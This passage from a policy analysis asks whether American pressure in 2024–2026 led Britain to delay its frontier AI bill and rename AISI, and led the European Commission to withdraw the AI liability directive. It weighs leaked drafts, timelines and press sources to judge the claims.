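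The American refusal to sign probably affected the British one, but perhaps only by making it much easier for Britain to act on its doubts about the text. If the United States had signed, Britain would have been the only G7 member to refuse, at a summit hosted by one of its closest partners. That would be an effect of the US election even if nobody in Washington had asked Britain for anything. But it would only be an effect on whether Britain signed, which is weak evidence about its safety rules.

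### Why signatures are a poor measure of retreat

The declaration was a "non-binding instrument", as the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) describes it. Britain did not drop, delay or weaken any rule by declining to sign it, and the governments that signed remained as free to deregulate as before.

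The declaration contained so little on safety that signing it did not show whether a government was concerned about AI risk. A government worried about frontier AI could reasonably decline to sign, and Britain's stated reason was roughly that the text did not do enough on security. A government that wanted looser rules could sign without giving anything up, as did France, which had been fighting binding rules on frontier models since 2023. Using the list of signatories to measure concern about AI safety would put France and China among the concerned and leave out Britain, which had started the series of summits and had a state institute testing frontier models.

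The European leaders who signed also sounded more like Vance than the difference in signatures suggests. Macron told the summit that AI needed rules to move forward, but he too favoured cutting red tape, as Hallam reports. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that AI had to be safe, announced that a European investment initiative had reached €200 billion, and promised to reduce the regulatory burden. "We have to cut red tape and we will", she said, according to *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). Fortune's headline for the story puts her promise directly after Vance's remarks, so it reads as his.

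Critics of the British refusal mostly worried about reputation. Andrew Dudfield, of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, said the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. He may well be right, but the refusal was at most a change of tone, and an ambiguous one, since ministers justified it by asking for more attention to security.

### What the speech could have caused

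Within two weeks of Vance's speech, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI, Britain renamed AISI, and reports appeared that the British government had delayed its frontier AI bill. This sequence makes it easy to credit Vance with a lot of influence. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda with Paris AI Action Summit Address* credited him with it on the day of the speech, before any government had had time to change course.

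Vance's remarks suggest that he was joining a trend. He told the audience that he liked to see a "deregulatory flavor" entering many of the summit's conversations. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) cites a New York Times reporter's impression, also from that day, that Europe appeared to be having second thoughts about its tough laws. Vance noticed this mood when he arrived, so his speech did not cause it, though Trump's victory three months earlier could have contributed.

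An explanation based on timing needs support from decision records, meaning the drafts, mandates and minutes that show when officials settled on something and why. EU member states had voted to support the Paris declaration five days before Vance's speech, so the EU's signature is not evidence of how it reacted to the speech, although without the records it would look like a defiant reply. The Council's files show that the Commission gave notice on 19 November 2024 that it intended to endorse the summit's statements, and that ministers authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. Member states discussed drafts three times in January, and every delegation had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

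The wording of the summit statement was almost settled by 7 February. The draft of that date, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), differs from the final text in one sentence, apart from footnotes and the number of participating countries. In the draft, participants had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, while in the final version they merely took note of discussions elsewhere. It isn't clear from the two texts who wanted the vaguer sentence. If Washington was still pressing for changes in those last days, it didn't get the ones it reportedly wanted, because "inclusive" and "sustainable" stayed in the title.

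A record of this kind could show that officials had made one of the three February decisions before the 11th, which would rule out the speech as its cause but not the election. Governments already knew about much of the pressure that Vance expressed in public. Trump had signed his orders on AI in January. Adamson and Madhani recall that Vance had already suggested the United States might rethink its NATO commitments if Europe cracked down on Musk's social network X. Shivaram (2025) described the speech as echoing Trump's existing criticism of Biden's more wary approach. A minister who wanted to avoid a quarrel could have started adjusting in November 2024, so a decision from December or January might still be anticipatory alignment.

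The speech may have had some effect of its own. The vice president put the American position on record in front of the leaders it concerned, which made new rules on American companies look riskier. The speech may also have given an excuse to ministers who already wanted lighter rules. But it is incomplete evidence of coercion. It shows who was applying pressure and roughly what they wanted, but not what would happen to a government that ignored them. It also bears more directly on content and privacy law, which Vance attacked by name, than on safety duties for frontier models.

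If Vance's warning about "tightening the screws" had any effect, it was most likely on Britain's frontier AI bill, because the bill would have applied largely to American developers and the government had not yet published it. Whether the warning made a difference depends on what ministers had decided about the bill before he gave it.

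## Britain's promised frontier AI bill

Britain's frontier AI bill was already late when Vance spoke in Paris. Labour had promised a law before it won the general election of July 2024, and its ministers had meant to publish a bill before Christmas 2024, but they still had not published one by November 2026. This is the clearest European case of a government failing to deliver a promised rule on frontier AI itself, and much of the press coverage blamed Trump.

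### The promise and the first slip

The promise comes from *Kickstart economic growth*, the economic chapter of the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, which committed the party to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the same passage, Labour promised to remove planning barriers to new data centres, and it called growth its first mission. The party evidently saw no conflict between courting the industry and regulating its largest firms. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had already outlined the idea in February 2024. He wanted a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

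The bill first slipped within two weeks of Labour taking office. On 17 July 2024 the King read out the new government's programme for Parliament, which included a promise to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models (*The King's Speech 2024*, 2024). Newspapers had expected an AI bill, but none of the programme's 39 bills was one. Osborne Clarke (2024), in *What did the UK King's Speech contain for business?*, thought that the bill's text was probably unfinished, or that ministers wanted more time for harder questions such as copyright. Horten (2024), in *Whatever happened to the AI Bill?*, pointed to reports that Kyle had met technology companies the month before as a possible partial explanation.

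All this happened in July, almost four months before the US election. The government was two weeks old and the bill's text was unfinished, so the prospect of a Trump victory is hardly needed to explain what happened, though ministers could have had it in mind.

### A modest bill

The plan became clearer that autumn. TechMarketView (2025) describes a short bill on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that would have required companies to submit their models to AISI for testing. Nine companies had voluntarily agreed to such tests in November 2023. The bill would have made their promises binding and turned AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

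The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank close to Labour, warned that even this would be hard to write. Experts disagreed about which risks were most pressing, and nobody knew what future models could do or how best to test them, although a law requiring tests would need some definition of a test.

In the week of the US election, Kyle told the Financial Times' Future of AI summit that the voluntary agreements were working but that leading developers needed a legal obligation, and he promised to legislate the following year, Tech Monitor reported. He showed no sign of alarm at Trump's victory. A month later he sounded more cautious, telling MPs that developers would face no stricter conditions under the law than under the voluntary framework and that he wanted to avoid "over-regulation", according to *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024). This could be an early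 sign of anticipatory alignment, but it would also be expected of him because he had always described the bill as putting existing promises into law.

In mid-January 2025 the government was still committed to the bill. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), dated 17 January, paraphrases the government as telling a House of Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation and that it would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the most powerful models. Trump took office on 20 January. On 10 February the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told the House of Lords that the government remained committed to legislation, but he now looked forward to engaging on the proposals "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

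In British government language, "in due course" means considerably later than "shortly". The change in wording is weak evidence, especially since one of the phrases is a paraphrase. But if it reflects a decision, ministers made that decision between 17 January and 10 February. That would be before Vance's speech of 11 February, and in the same few weeks as Trump's inauguration and first AI orders.

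### The report of February 2025

The main evidence for American influence is a Guardian report from late February 2025. Anonymous Labour sources told the newspaper that the bill would not appear before the summer, because ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* says there were three sources.

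Two of the sources gave accounts that are hard to reconcile. A senior figure said there were still "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like", as quoted in Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. Another source said that officials had prepared a bill before Christmas and that ministers were reluctant to introduce it. Perhaps both were right, and there was a draft that ministers had never approved. If the senior figure was right, the bill was late partly because the government had not decided what to put in it, which had little to do with Washington.

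The sources may also have had reasons for telling the story as they did. A source who wanted the bill could embarrass ministers by saying they were giving in to Trump, and one responsible for a late draft might also prefer to blame him.

Many other accounts repeat the claim but add little independent support. Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, credits its account to the Guardian, as do Computing and Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump*. Computing writes that fear of an American backlash had "repeatedly" delayed the bill, which is stronger than anything its quoted sources say.

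Jackson also cites one named politician, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons technology committee. She said her committee had asked Vallance whether the missing bill was a response to Vance and Musk's criticism of Europe's approach. Onwurah had worked on the policy with Kyle in opposition and knew it well. But she raised the link only as a question, and the department's reply did not answer it. A spokesperson said the government was refining proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment".

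The second motive in the Guardian's report is economic, as ministers worried about driving away AI companies. That worry could be a shared pressure that would have existed under any American president, or a competitive response to Trump's deregulation. City AM says ministers particularly feared discouraging American firms, which suggests a competitive response, but the sources don't settle the question.

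Fear of losing investment was a slightly odd reason to hold back this bill. Kyle had said that it would demand no more than the companies had already agreed to, and they would not obviously escape a testing rule by locating their offices elsewhere. Jackson cites a Microsoft estimate that a five-year delay in rolling out AI would cost Britain more than £150 billion, but that figure concerns adoption across the whole economy, which testing a few models before release need not delay by anything like five years. Investors do respond to signals, however, and companies may have disliked losing the freedom to withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. Even so, because the bill was modest, the diplomatic motive looks somewhat more important relative to the economic one.

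### The Action Plan and the turn to growth

The case for domestic causes rests largely on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the AI industry. Ministers commissioned it in July 2024 from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped organise the Bletchley summit. Taylor Wessing (2024), another law firm, noted in November that the plan would consider whether AI needed regulatory reform. The government published the plan on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office. It accepted all 50 recommendations at least in part, as Baroness Kidron said in a Lords debate recorded on Parallel Parliament.

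Kyle had described the same turn on 5 November 2024, while Americans were still voting. He told peers that his department was "shifting its focus" towards economic growth, which would pay for defence and public services, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). He also boasted of more than £24 billion in AI investment promised at a summit the previous month, much of it for data centres. A month later, with Biden still president, he told MPs that British business lagged far behind American business in adopting digital technology, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024).

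Labour had campaigned on raising flat wages and productivity, and it would have wanted AI investment and data centres even if Trump had lost the US election in November 2024.

It is harder to show that this enthusiasm stopped the bill. Jackson points out that the Action Plan made little mention of safety, but Clifford recommended that the government keep supporting and expanding AISI. In the week the government published his plan, it also told the Commons committee that it would consult on binding rules. For six months ministers had pursued growth and promised a frontier law at the same time. Their enthusiasm for growth was present throughout, so it can't by itself explain why they became more hesitant at the end. It can explain why the bill was small, why nobody hurried it, and why it was among the easier things to give up once it became a diplomatic problem.

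### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Kyle announced that AISI was changing its name. The change looked to many people like a gesture to Washington, as had the refusal to sign in Paris.

AISI's work changed less than its name. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it set up a team with the interior ministry to study criminal misuse. The institute had worked on weapons and cyber-attacks from the start. The announcement also said that AISI would not focus on freedom of speech. This is the part most easily read as a message to the Americans, because it came so soon after Vance's speech.

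AISI kept testing models after Kyle changed its name, so if he did so to please Washington, he conceded very little. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

The institute lost more when the bill stalled. Kyle had promised it independence from his department, and the bill would have given it a legal claim on the models it tested. Without the bill, it depends on the companies' goodwill. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company and the public authorities disagree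 about safety.

### Were AI rules part of a bargain?

Two occasions in 2025 could have supplied evidence that Britain gave up its bill in return for something. The first was Starmer's visit to Washington, a few days after the Guardian's report. At a joint press conference with Trump on 27 February, Starmer said that both countries were seizing AI's opportunities instead of over-regulating it. He and Trump also announced that they would start work on an economic deal centred on advanced technology, and Trump suggested that a trade agreement could spare Britain from tariffs.

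During tariff negotiations, Starmer publicly told Trump that Britain would not regulate AI heavily. But neither leader mentioned a frontier bill or described British AI rules as a concession. Starmer seems to have thought Britain would give up little by agreeing with Trump on AI. City AM reported that his ambassador in Washington, Peter Mandelson, had drafted proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment. For a government with that plan, pleasing Washington and attracting investment were almost the same policy. Critch and Luke, who reject the idea that Britain simply followed Trump, note that the press at the time explained the bill's delay as one of several moves to avoid tariffs.

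The second occasion was the technology agreement that the two governments signed in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It is a memorandum of understanding on AI, nuclear power and quantum computing, with no legal force. Both governments promised to promote "pro-innovation" AI policy, a vague term that could cover many policies. They also agreed that AISI would work more closely with its American counterpart on testing advanced models. The text has no clause on British frontier AI legislation. Three months earlier, ministers had already delayed the bill until 2026, so they had no bill left to offer as a concession, though one could argue that the delay was itself a concession made in advance.

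Washington did press Britain on two technology policies other than the bill. On 21 February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over digital services taxes, including Britain's, which fall mainly on American platforms. Britain kept its tax when it agreed a trade deal with him in May. In January 2025 British officials had also secretly ordered Apple to give them a way into encrypted iCloud data. Trump and other American officials objected openly, and in August his director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to withdraw the order.

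In each of these disputes, an American official named the British measure and said what they wanted. No American official is known to have done the same with the frontier bill. Someone may have raised it in private, and because the bill was unpublished, critics had nothing specific to attack. But this administration liked to announce the concessions it won, and it never announced one on the frontier bill.

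Britain kept a tax that Trump had threatened to punish but postponed a bill that he had never publicly mentioned. This counts against inducement. It fits anticipatory alignment rather well, because the tax raises money every year, whereas Britain could postpone an unpublished bill without losing anything.

### The bill grows

In April 2025 the bill's scope seemed to change. Vallance told the Lords that the proposals had to be proportionate, according to Parallel Parliament. He signalled that the law would cover artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities in every area, and leave out anything that existing regulators already covered. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, concluded that ministers might reserve the bill for more advanced technology than anyone had expected.

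By June the plan had changed again. The Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill covering both safety and copyright. Tech Monitor, summarising the report, wrote that the bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which sources thought might come in May 2026. In about six months the government had gone from planning a short law on testing language models to planning one on AI systems that did not yet exist, and then a broad one that included copyright, the most bitterly disputed question in British AI policy.

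The dispute was over the government's proposal to let AI companies train their models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. Newspapers, musicians and publishers campaigned against the plan, and a majority in the Lords sided with them. Peers added a requirement to an unrelated data bill that developers disclose which works they had used, and kept restoring it after the Commons removed it. MPs rejected it again on 22 May 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*, 2025). Ministers had an obvious interest in promising to settle copyright in a later bill.

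TechMarketView blames the original delay on the wish to align with Trump, and attributes the bill's wider scope largely to the copyright fight. That explanation seems about right. Joining the frontier rules to the copyright question made a quick law almost impossible, because rules that most of the industry had already accepted now had to wait for copyright legislation that much of it would oppose.

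If copyright was an excuse for a delay that ministers wanted anyway, it was a politically damaging one. The government repeatedly lost votes on it in the Lords over several weeks, and came out under pressure to make AI developers, most of them American, disclose what they had trained on. If ministers had mainly wanted to keep American companies happy, they would have done better to leave copyright out and quietly let the narrow bill die. On the other hand, a promise to legislate in a year's time annoys few people in the meantime.

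The bill's changes of subject also partly support a source's claim to the Guardian in February that there were no hard proposals. If the government had already finished a bill and was only waiting for more favorable politics in Washington, it would have had less reason to redesign it twice.

### The last year under Starmer

Kyle left the technology department in September 2025, and Liz Kendall succeeded him. Soon afterwards, PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025) noted that Kyle had said more than a year earlier that he was committed to AI legislation. A new parliamentary session opened in 2026 without the frontier bill.

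In September 2026 the Guardian reported that Starmer's ministers had explored making pre-release testing compulsory, and that the work lapsed in his last months in office. Compulsory testing was the core of the 2024 plan. If ministers were still working on it after February 2025, they had not permanently abandoned it to please Trump, whatever they had decided that winter.

The lapse seems to have had mostly domestic causes. A prime minister on the way out has little authority to push through a contested bill, and a successor may want to choose his own priorities. But the change of leader can't explain anything that happened in 2025, and it didn't produce a bill at once. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no movement in September 2026 under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose government later took up frontier safety again. In August 2026,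 Narayan's position was that Britain could legislate if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, a condition the manifesto had not set.

### Fear of Washington without a demand

There is much stronger evidence that Britain aligned itself with American wishes in advance than that the United States directly demanded it. Unnamed people in the governing party said that ministers were worried about Washington's reaction, the government weakened its promise of a consultation within weeks of Trump's inauguration, and Starmer then promoted Britain's light-touch approach to regulation to Trump in person. Nobody has produced a letter, a negotiating text or an on-the-record statement in which the Americans asked Britain to drop the bill.

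Such requests sometimes become public. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not to give AISI new models before release, and had then withdrawn the request. This was a direct intervention against British safety testing, but it came more than a year after the bill stalled, and the administration made the request to the companies, not to the British government. The bill might have given companies a stronger reason to refuse by legally requiring them to submit their models in Britain.

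The evidence that Britain delayed the bill to align with Washington is still weak, because much of it comes from one newspaper report and from sources who partly contradict each other. Alignment is also only part of the explanation. The bill missed its first chance in July 2024, its drafters had trouble deciding what it was for, and copyright would have taken up much of 2025 anyway.

If Harris had won, all of those difficulties would have remained. But Biden's government had its own institute for testing models and had agreed to work with the British one. A Harris administration would have had little reason to resent a law that made such tests compulsory. It seems more likely than not that the British government would have published its consultation in the first half of 2025, roughly as promised. It is much less certain that Parliament would have passed a law by now.

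## The EU's withdrawn AI liability directive and the competitiveness agenda

On the evening of 11 February 2025, hours after Vance's speech in Paris, the European Commission published its plans for the year, including a list of 37 proposals it intended to withdraw. One was a directive on liability for harm from AI. No other European decision that winter followed the speech so closely. The Euractiv article *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) linked the two events in its headline.

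### What the directive would have done

The Commission proposed the directive in September 2022 as a companion to the AI Act. The Act sets requirements for companies to meet before anything goes wrong, while the directive covered lawsuits by victims. Claimants ordinarily have to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. With AI, much of the evidence is inside a system that the victim can't examine.

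*When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) describes the two remedies. Under Article 3, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system if the claimant first showed enough to make the claim plausible. The court would have had to protect trade secrets. If the company refused to disclose the evidence, the court would have presumed that the company had breached the relevant duty of care, unless it could show otherwise.

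Once a claimant had established a fault, Article 4 would have let the court presume that the fault caused what the AI system did. For developers of high-risk systems, the relevant faults were breaches of the AI Act: poor data, lack of transparency, ineffective human oversight, inadequate accuracy or cybersecurity, and failure to correct problems. Developers could have rebutted this presumption too.

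Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan applicant, and she suspects it discriminates against her ethnic group. Under the directive, she could have asked a court for documents about the data used to develop the software. If they showed that the developer had neglected the Act's rules on data quality, the court could have presumed that this neglect led to the refusal, and the developer would have had to prove that it didn't. She would still have had to prove she suffered damage.

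Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), identifies weaknesses in the proposal. She criticises the vague wording of its main tests, including what makes a claim "plausible", and notes a recital suggesting that the directive would not cover harm from a human decision on which the software had only advised. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might have got nothing if a loan officer had made the final decision.

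The EU had already adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective software even if they were not at fault, but only for injuries, damaged property and lost data. The AI liability directive would have mattered most for other harms, such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss.

The directive would have been a general liability law, not a frontier safety rule. It would not have required anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities or hold back an unsafe one. It might have affected frontier companies indirectly, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the European Parliament's research service pointed to problems if large language models such as ChatGPT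 fell outside the product liability rules. Abandoning the directive was a retreat, but it is weak evidence about the EU's attitude to catastrophic risk.

### The competitiveness agenda before and after the US vote

The Commission justified the withdrawal partly by its wish to make Europe more competitive, and most of that agenda is older than Trump's victory. EU leaders called for a "new European competitiveness deal" in April 2024. On 18 July 2024, while Biden was still running for re-election, the European Parliament elected Ursula von der Leyen to a second term as Commission president, on the basis of political guidelines that put prosperity and competitiveness first. She promised to make business easier and to review all EU law for rules to simplify.

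The guidelines did not end work on the liability directive. Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that in the same month the Commission sent Parliament and the member states an updated version, which was aligned with the finished AI Act and gave more responsibility to companies that deploy AI.

Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, made the intellectual case for the agenda in a report published on 9 September 2024, two months before the US vote. He found that European labour productivity had risen from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, but had since fallen below 80%. He attributed about 70% of the gap in GDP per person to lower productivity, and much of the recent divergence to Europe's weakness in digital technology. He thought the EU needed an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year, or 4.4–4.7% of its GDP, to catch up. Europe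 also trailed in private AI investment, which Nannini puts at about $67 billion in the United States and $8 billion in Europe in 2023.

Draghi also wrote that the EU's "regulatory stance towards tech companies hampers innovation", as Nannini quotes him. He counted around 100 technology laws and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. He complained that the AI Act put extra requirements on general-purpose models above a set amount of computing power, a threshold that some leading models had already passed. But he was at least as worried about fragmentation, the 27 sets of national rules that a growing company has to deal with. That concern was a reason to adopt a common European law on liability.

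Most of what Draghi wanted was expensive, and governments disagreed about how to pay for it. The Commission can withdraw a proposal without new spending, so simplification was always likely to move faster than the rest of his programme.

On 8 November 2024, three days after the US election, EU leaders adopted the Budapest Declaration, which called for a "simplification revolution" and asked the Commission for proposals to cut companies' reporting requirements by at least 25%. The Commission had already set itself that target in 2023, and three days is too short to develop a European economic strategy. On 29 January 2025, nine days after Trump's inauguration, the Commission published the Competitiveness Compass, a plan for carrying out Draghi's ideas, with a higher target of 35% for small and medium-sized companies. Trump's return may have made this agenda feel more urgent, but the EU had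 set its direction before he won.

The agenda still doesn't explain why the Commission dropped this particular law. For that, the drafts of its work programme are more useful.

### How the directive got onto the list

Euractiv called the directive a late addition to the list of withdrawals, and the leaked drafts support this. Shortly before the Commission adopted its programme, Agence Europe saw a draft with 28 possible withdrawals (*Work programme for 2025 focused on simplifying EU rules*). Leaked draft annexes (European Commission, 2025) also listed 28 withdrawals, but still had the liability directive among the proposals the Commission meant to keep. The final list, in the European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), has 37 items, and the directive is number 32.

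But the leaked list carried a note that officials would add more files, and they later added eleven and removed two. The other ten additions included proposals on value added tax, government bonds, the return of migrants and equal treatment of disabled and older people. A speech about AI probably did not affect most of these. Officials also did not simply become keener to cut, since one of the two proposals they spared was a law on access to financial data, which the draft had marked for withdrawal because it would burden companies.

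Even so, the AI directive was unusual among the eleven additions. Nine dated from 2018 or earlier, and the Commission described six of them as "blocked". The other two were the AI directive, from 2022, and a 2023 proposal on patents. For these, the Commission said only that it saw "no foreseeable agreement" and would consider another proposal or approach. It had evidently chosen to drop two fairly recent proposals along with many stalled ones.

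The records leave a gap of several hours on 11 February in which the commissioners could have decided to withdraw the directive, so it is not clear whether they had heard about Vance's speech by then. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 2514th meeting of the Commission* (2025) shows that they met in Strasbourg that day. Bertuzzi's *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped* (2025), a story for the news service MLex, reported by 20:48 GMT, or 21:48 in Strasbourg, that they had made the decision that day. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive* confirms that the Commission published the programme the same evening.

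The matching dates don't show that the Commission withdrew the directive in reaction to the speech. The Good Lobby, a transparency group, had already announced in *The European Commission's Work Programme for 2025* that the programme was due in Strasbourg the following Tuesday, which was also the day the summit ended. Commissioners' chiefs of staff usually settle most of a text like this before the commissioners meet. A last-minute reaction was still possible, because adding one line to an annex takes minutes.

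Bertuzzi points instead to a disagreement inside the Commission. He reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, pushed hard for the withdrawal, while Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner responsible for the directive, was not fully committed to defending it. Nannini adds that McGrath publicly defended the directive on the day of the decision. Both accounts may be true, since a commissioner can defend a proposal in public without fighting for it among his colleagues. If so, the directive was a late addition because Virkkunen won the argument late.

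### Was agreement out of reach?

The official reason for withdrawing the directive was that Parliament and the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, were unlikely to agree on it. Sasdelli describes the governments' diplomats as indifferent from the start, partly because the EU was revising its product liability rules at the same time.

Many governments disliked the directive once they looked at it closely. In 2024 Hungary, then chairing the Council, sent them a questionnaire, and the disclosure of evidence "raised the most discussions", according to Nannini. Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania noted that their courts had no comparable procedure. Czechia observed that nobody had produced real cases showing the need for a new law. Even countries that supported the directive's aims, such as the Netherlands and Sweden, found it too complicated.

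France led the opposition to the directive. By October 2024, before the US election, it was telling other governments that the proposal did not seem justified and might "do more harm than good". French opposition to binding rules on foundation models also began before the election. France argued that national liability law was already adequate, an argument with no obvious connection to Trump.

Parliament was split too. Axel Voss, a German conservative who was leading its work on the directive, opened a consultation in January 2025 and published a timetable that ran into 2026. Kroet's *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* reports that in the same month Kosma Złotowski, who was drafting an opinion for the internal market committee, called the directive "premature and unnecessary". The committee published its opinion on 24 February, in which the liberals, a far-right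 group and the European People's Party, to which both Voss and von der Leyen belong, rejected the proposal.

So the Commission's forecast was reasonable, but Parliament and the Council had not yet begun negotiating. The Council had held preliminary discussions, and Poland, which chaired it in early 2025, wanted to continue, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Maroš Šefčovič, who presented the work programme on 12 February, said that some of the withdrawn proposals had been stuck for many years. That was hardly true of the liability directive, which had mostly been on hold until the AI Act was finished.

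EU proposals also often stall without agreement. The Commission had proposed the equal treatment directive in 2008, and it was on the same list. Disagreement shows that the AI directive was weak, but it doesn't explain why the Commission gave up on it after two and a half years when it had let the equal treatment directive wait for sixteen.

Mügge and Saari (2025), in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, still attribute the withdrawal mainly to disagreement. They think the directive failed to gather enough support, and they don't see its withdrawal as part of a coordinated drive to deregulate. This explanation fits the Council's record well, but it fits less well with Bertuzzi's report that Virkkunen pushed hard for the withdrawal.

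### Virkkunen's denial and her later argument

Three days after the withdrawal, newspapers were asking whether Trump was behind it. Virkkunen told the Financial Times that he was not. She said the Commission had acted to make the EU more competitive by cutting red tape (Gülen, 2025, *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence*).

Her denial is weak evidence for or against American pressure. As Mügge and Saari note, admitting to such pressure would have hurt the EU's pride and credibility, so she would have denied it whether or not it existed. The reason she did give is better evidence, because it matches what the Commission had been saying since July 2024.

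In April 2025 Virkkunen gave Parliament's legal affairs committee a different argument. She said the directive would never have produced uniform rules, because each country writes a directive's goals into its own law. She preferred regulations, which apply directly and identically in every member state. Agence Europe, a news agency that covers the EU institutions, headlined its report *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs*.

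She was right about directives, and this one explicitly let countries keep rules that were more generous to claimants. But the Commission did not propose a regulation in its place. That left 27 national systems without even a common minimum, a less uniform result than the one she was criticising. At the Paris summit, von der Leyen had praised the AI Act for replacing 27 national regulations with one set of rules, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The same reasoning would have favoured a single EU law on liability.

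Nannini's main argument is that the withdrawal made Europe less competitive, because a small European company now has to understand 27 liability systems, while a large American one has the lawyers to do so. He cites estimates that fragmented regulation costs the EU 5–10% of its GDP, but those estimates cover the whole single market and don't measure how much this directive would have helped.

The directive probably wouldn't have helped companies much. Frattone points out that it would have left each country's basic liability rules in place, so companies would have needed national lawyers anyway. She concludes that the withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses. Peter Craddock, a lawyer, told IAPP that differences between national rules usually don't change the outcome of a case much.

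If Frattone is right, the withdrawal had little effect on competitiveness, and its main value to the Commission was as a visible example of simplification. Virkkunen made a better argument at the same hearing, that the EU should fully implement the AI Act and simplify its existing digital laws before proposing new ones. That explains why the Commission would drop an unfinished law that was doing no harm.

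### Lobbying and the gesture to Washington

Voss told IAPP that the reason for the withdrawal "likely lies in pressure from industry lobbyists", and that large technology companies were terrified of being held accountable for their AI systems. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include several large American technology companies, welcomed the withdrawal. Industry had argued that the product liability rules were enough.

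Voss knew the directive better than almost anyone, but he alleged a motive without citing a meeting or document to support it. He was also defending his own project. Nannini reports that a LinkedIn post in which Voss attacked the decision disappeared within 24 hours, and assumes that his party's leaders had pressured him. If they had, it would suggest that the party wanted to protect its simplification agenda, which it could have done without any lobbying.

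Voss made a more credible complaint in April 2025, when he and Brando Benifei, a centre-left Italian colleague, reminded the Commission that negotiators had taken safeguards out of the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would supply them. Because the EU abandoned the directive, it had in effect weakened the Act without replacing those safeguards.

As in France in 2023, corporate lobbying would not amount to pressure from Washington, and the companies had also opposed the directive when Biden was president. Trump's victory may have made them bolder or made commissioners more willing to listen, but nobody has shown that it did either.

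The withdrawal could still have been a gesture to Washington. Nannini writes that its timing suggests a deliberate move to align EU policy more closely with American priorities, because the decision coincided with the summit and resembled what the Americans wanted. But his account of the Council is stronger evidence against this explanation, since it shows governments turning against the directive before Trump won. Frattone accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but adds that the directive's future "did not look so bright before the summit".

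The withdrawal was also an odd concession, because Vance had not named the directive in Paris and no American official is known to have asked for it to be dropped. There is therefore almost no evidence for inducement. Anticipatory alignment is harder to exclude, because a government that wants to please a powerful ally may well give up something it no longer values.

### An expendable proposal

The Commission was committed enough to the directive to update it in July 2024 but had given it up by February 2025. Between those dates, Draghi delivered his report, a new team of commissioners that included Virkkunen took office on 1 December, and Trump won the US election. It is impossible to tell from the dates alone which of these led to the withdrawal, but the first two are more directly connected to it. Draghi's report made the number of EU digital laws a political embarrassment, and Virkkunen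 reportedly led the push to drop the directive.

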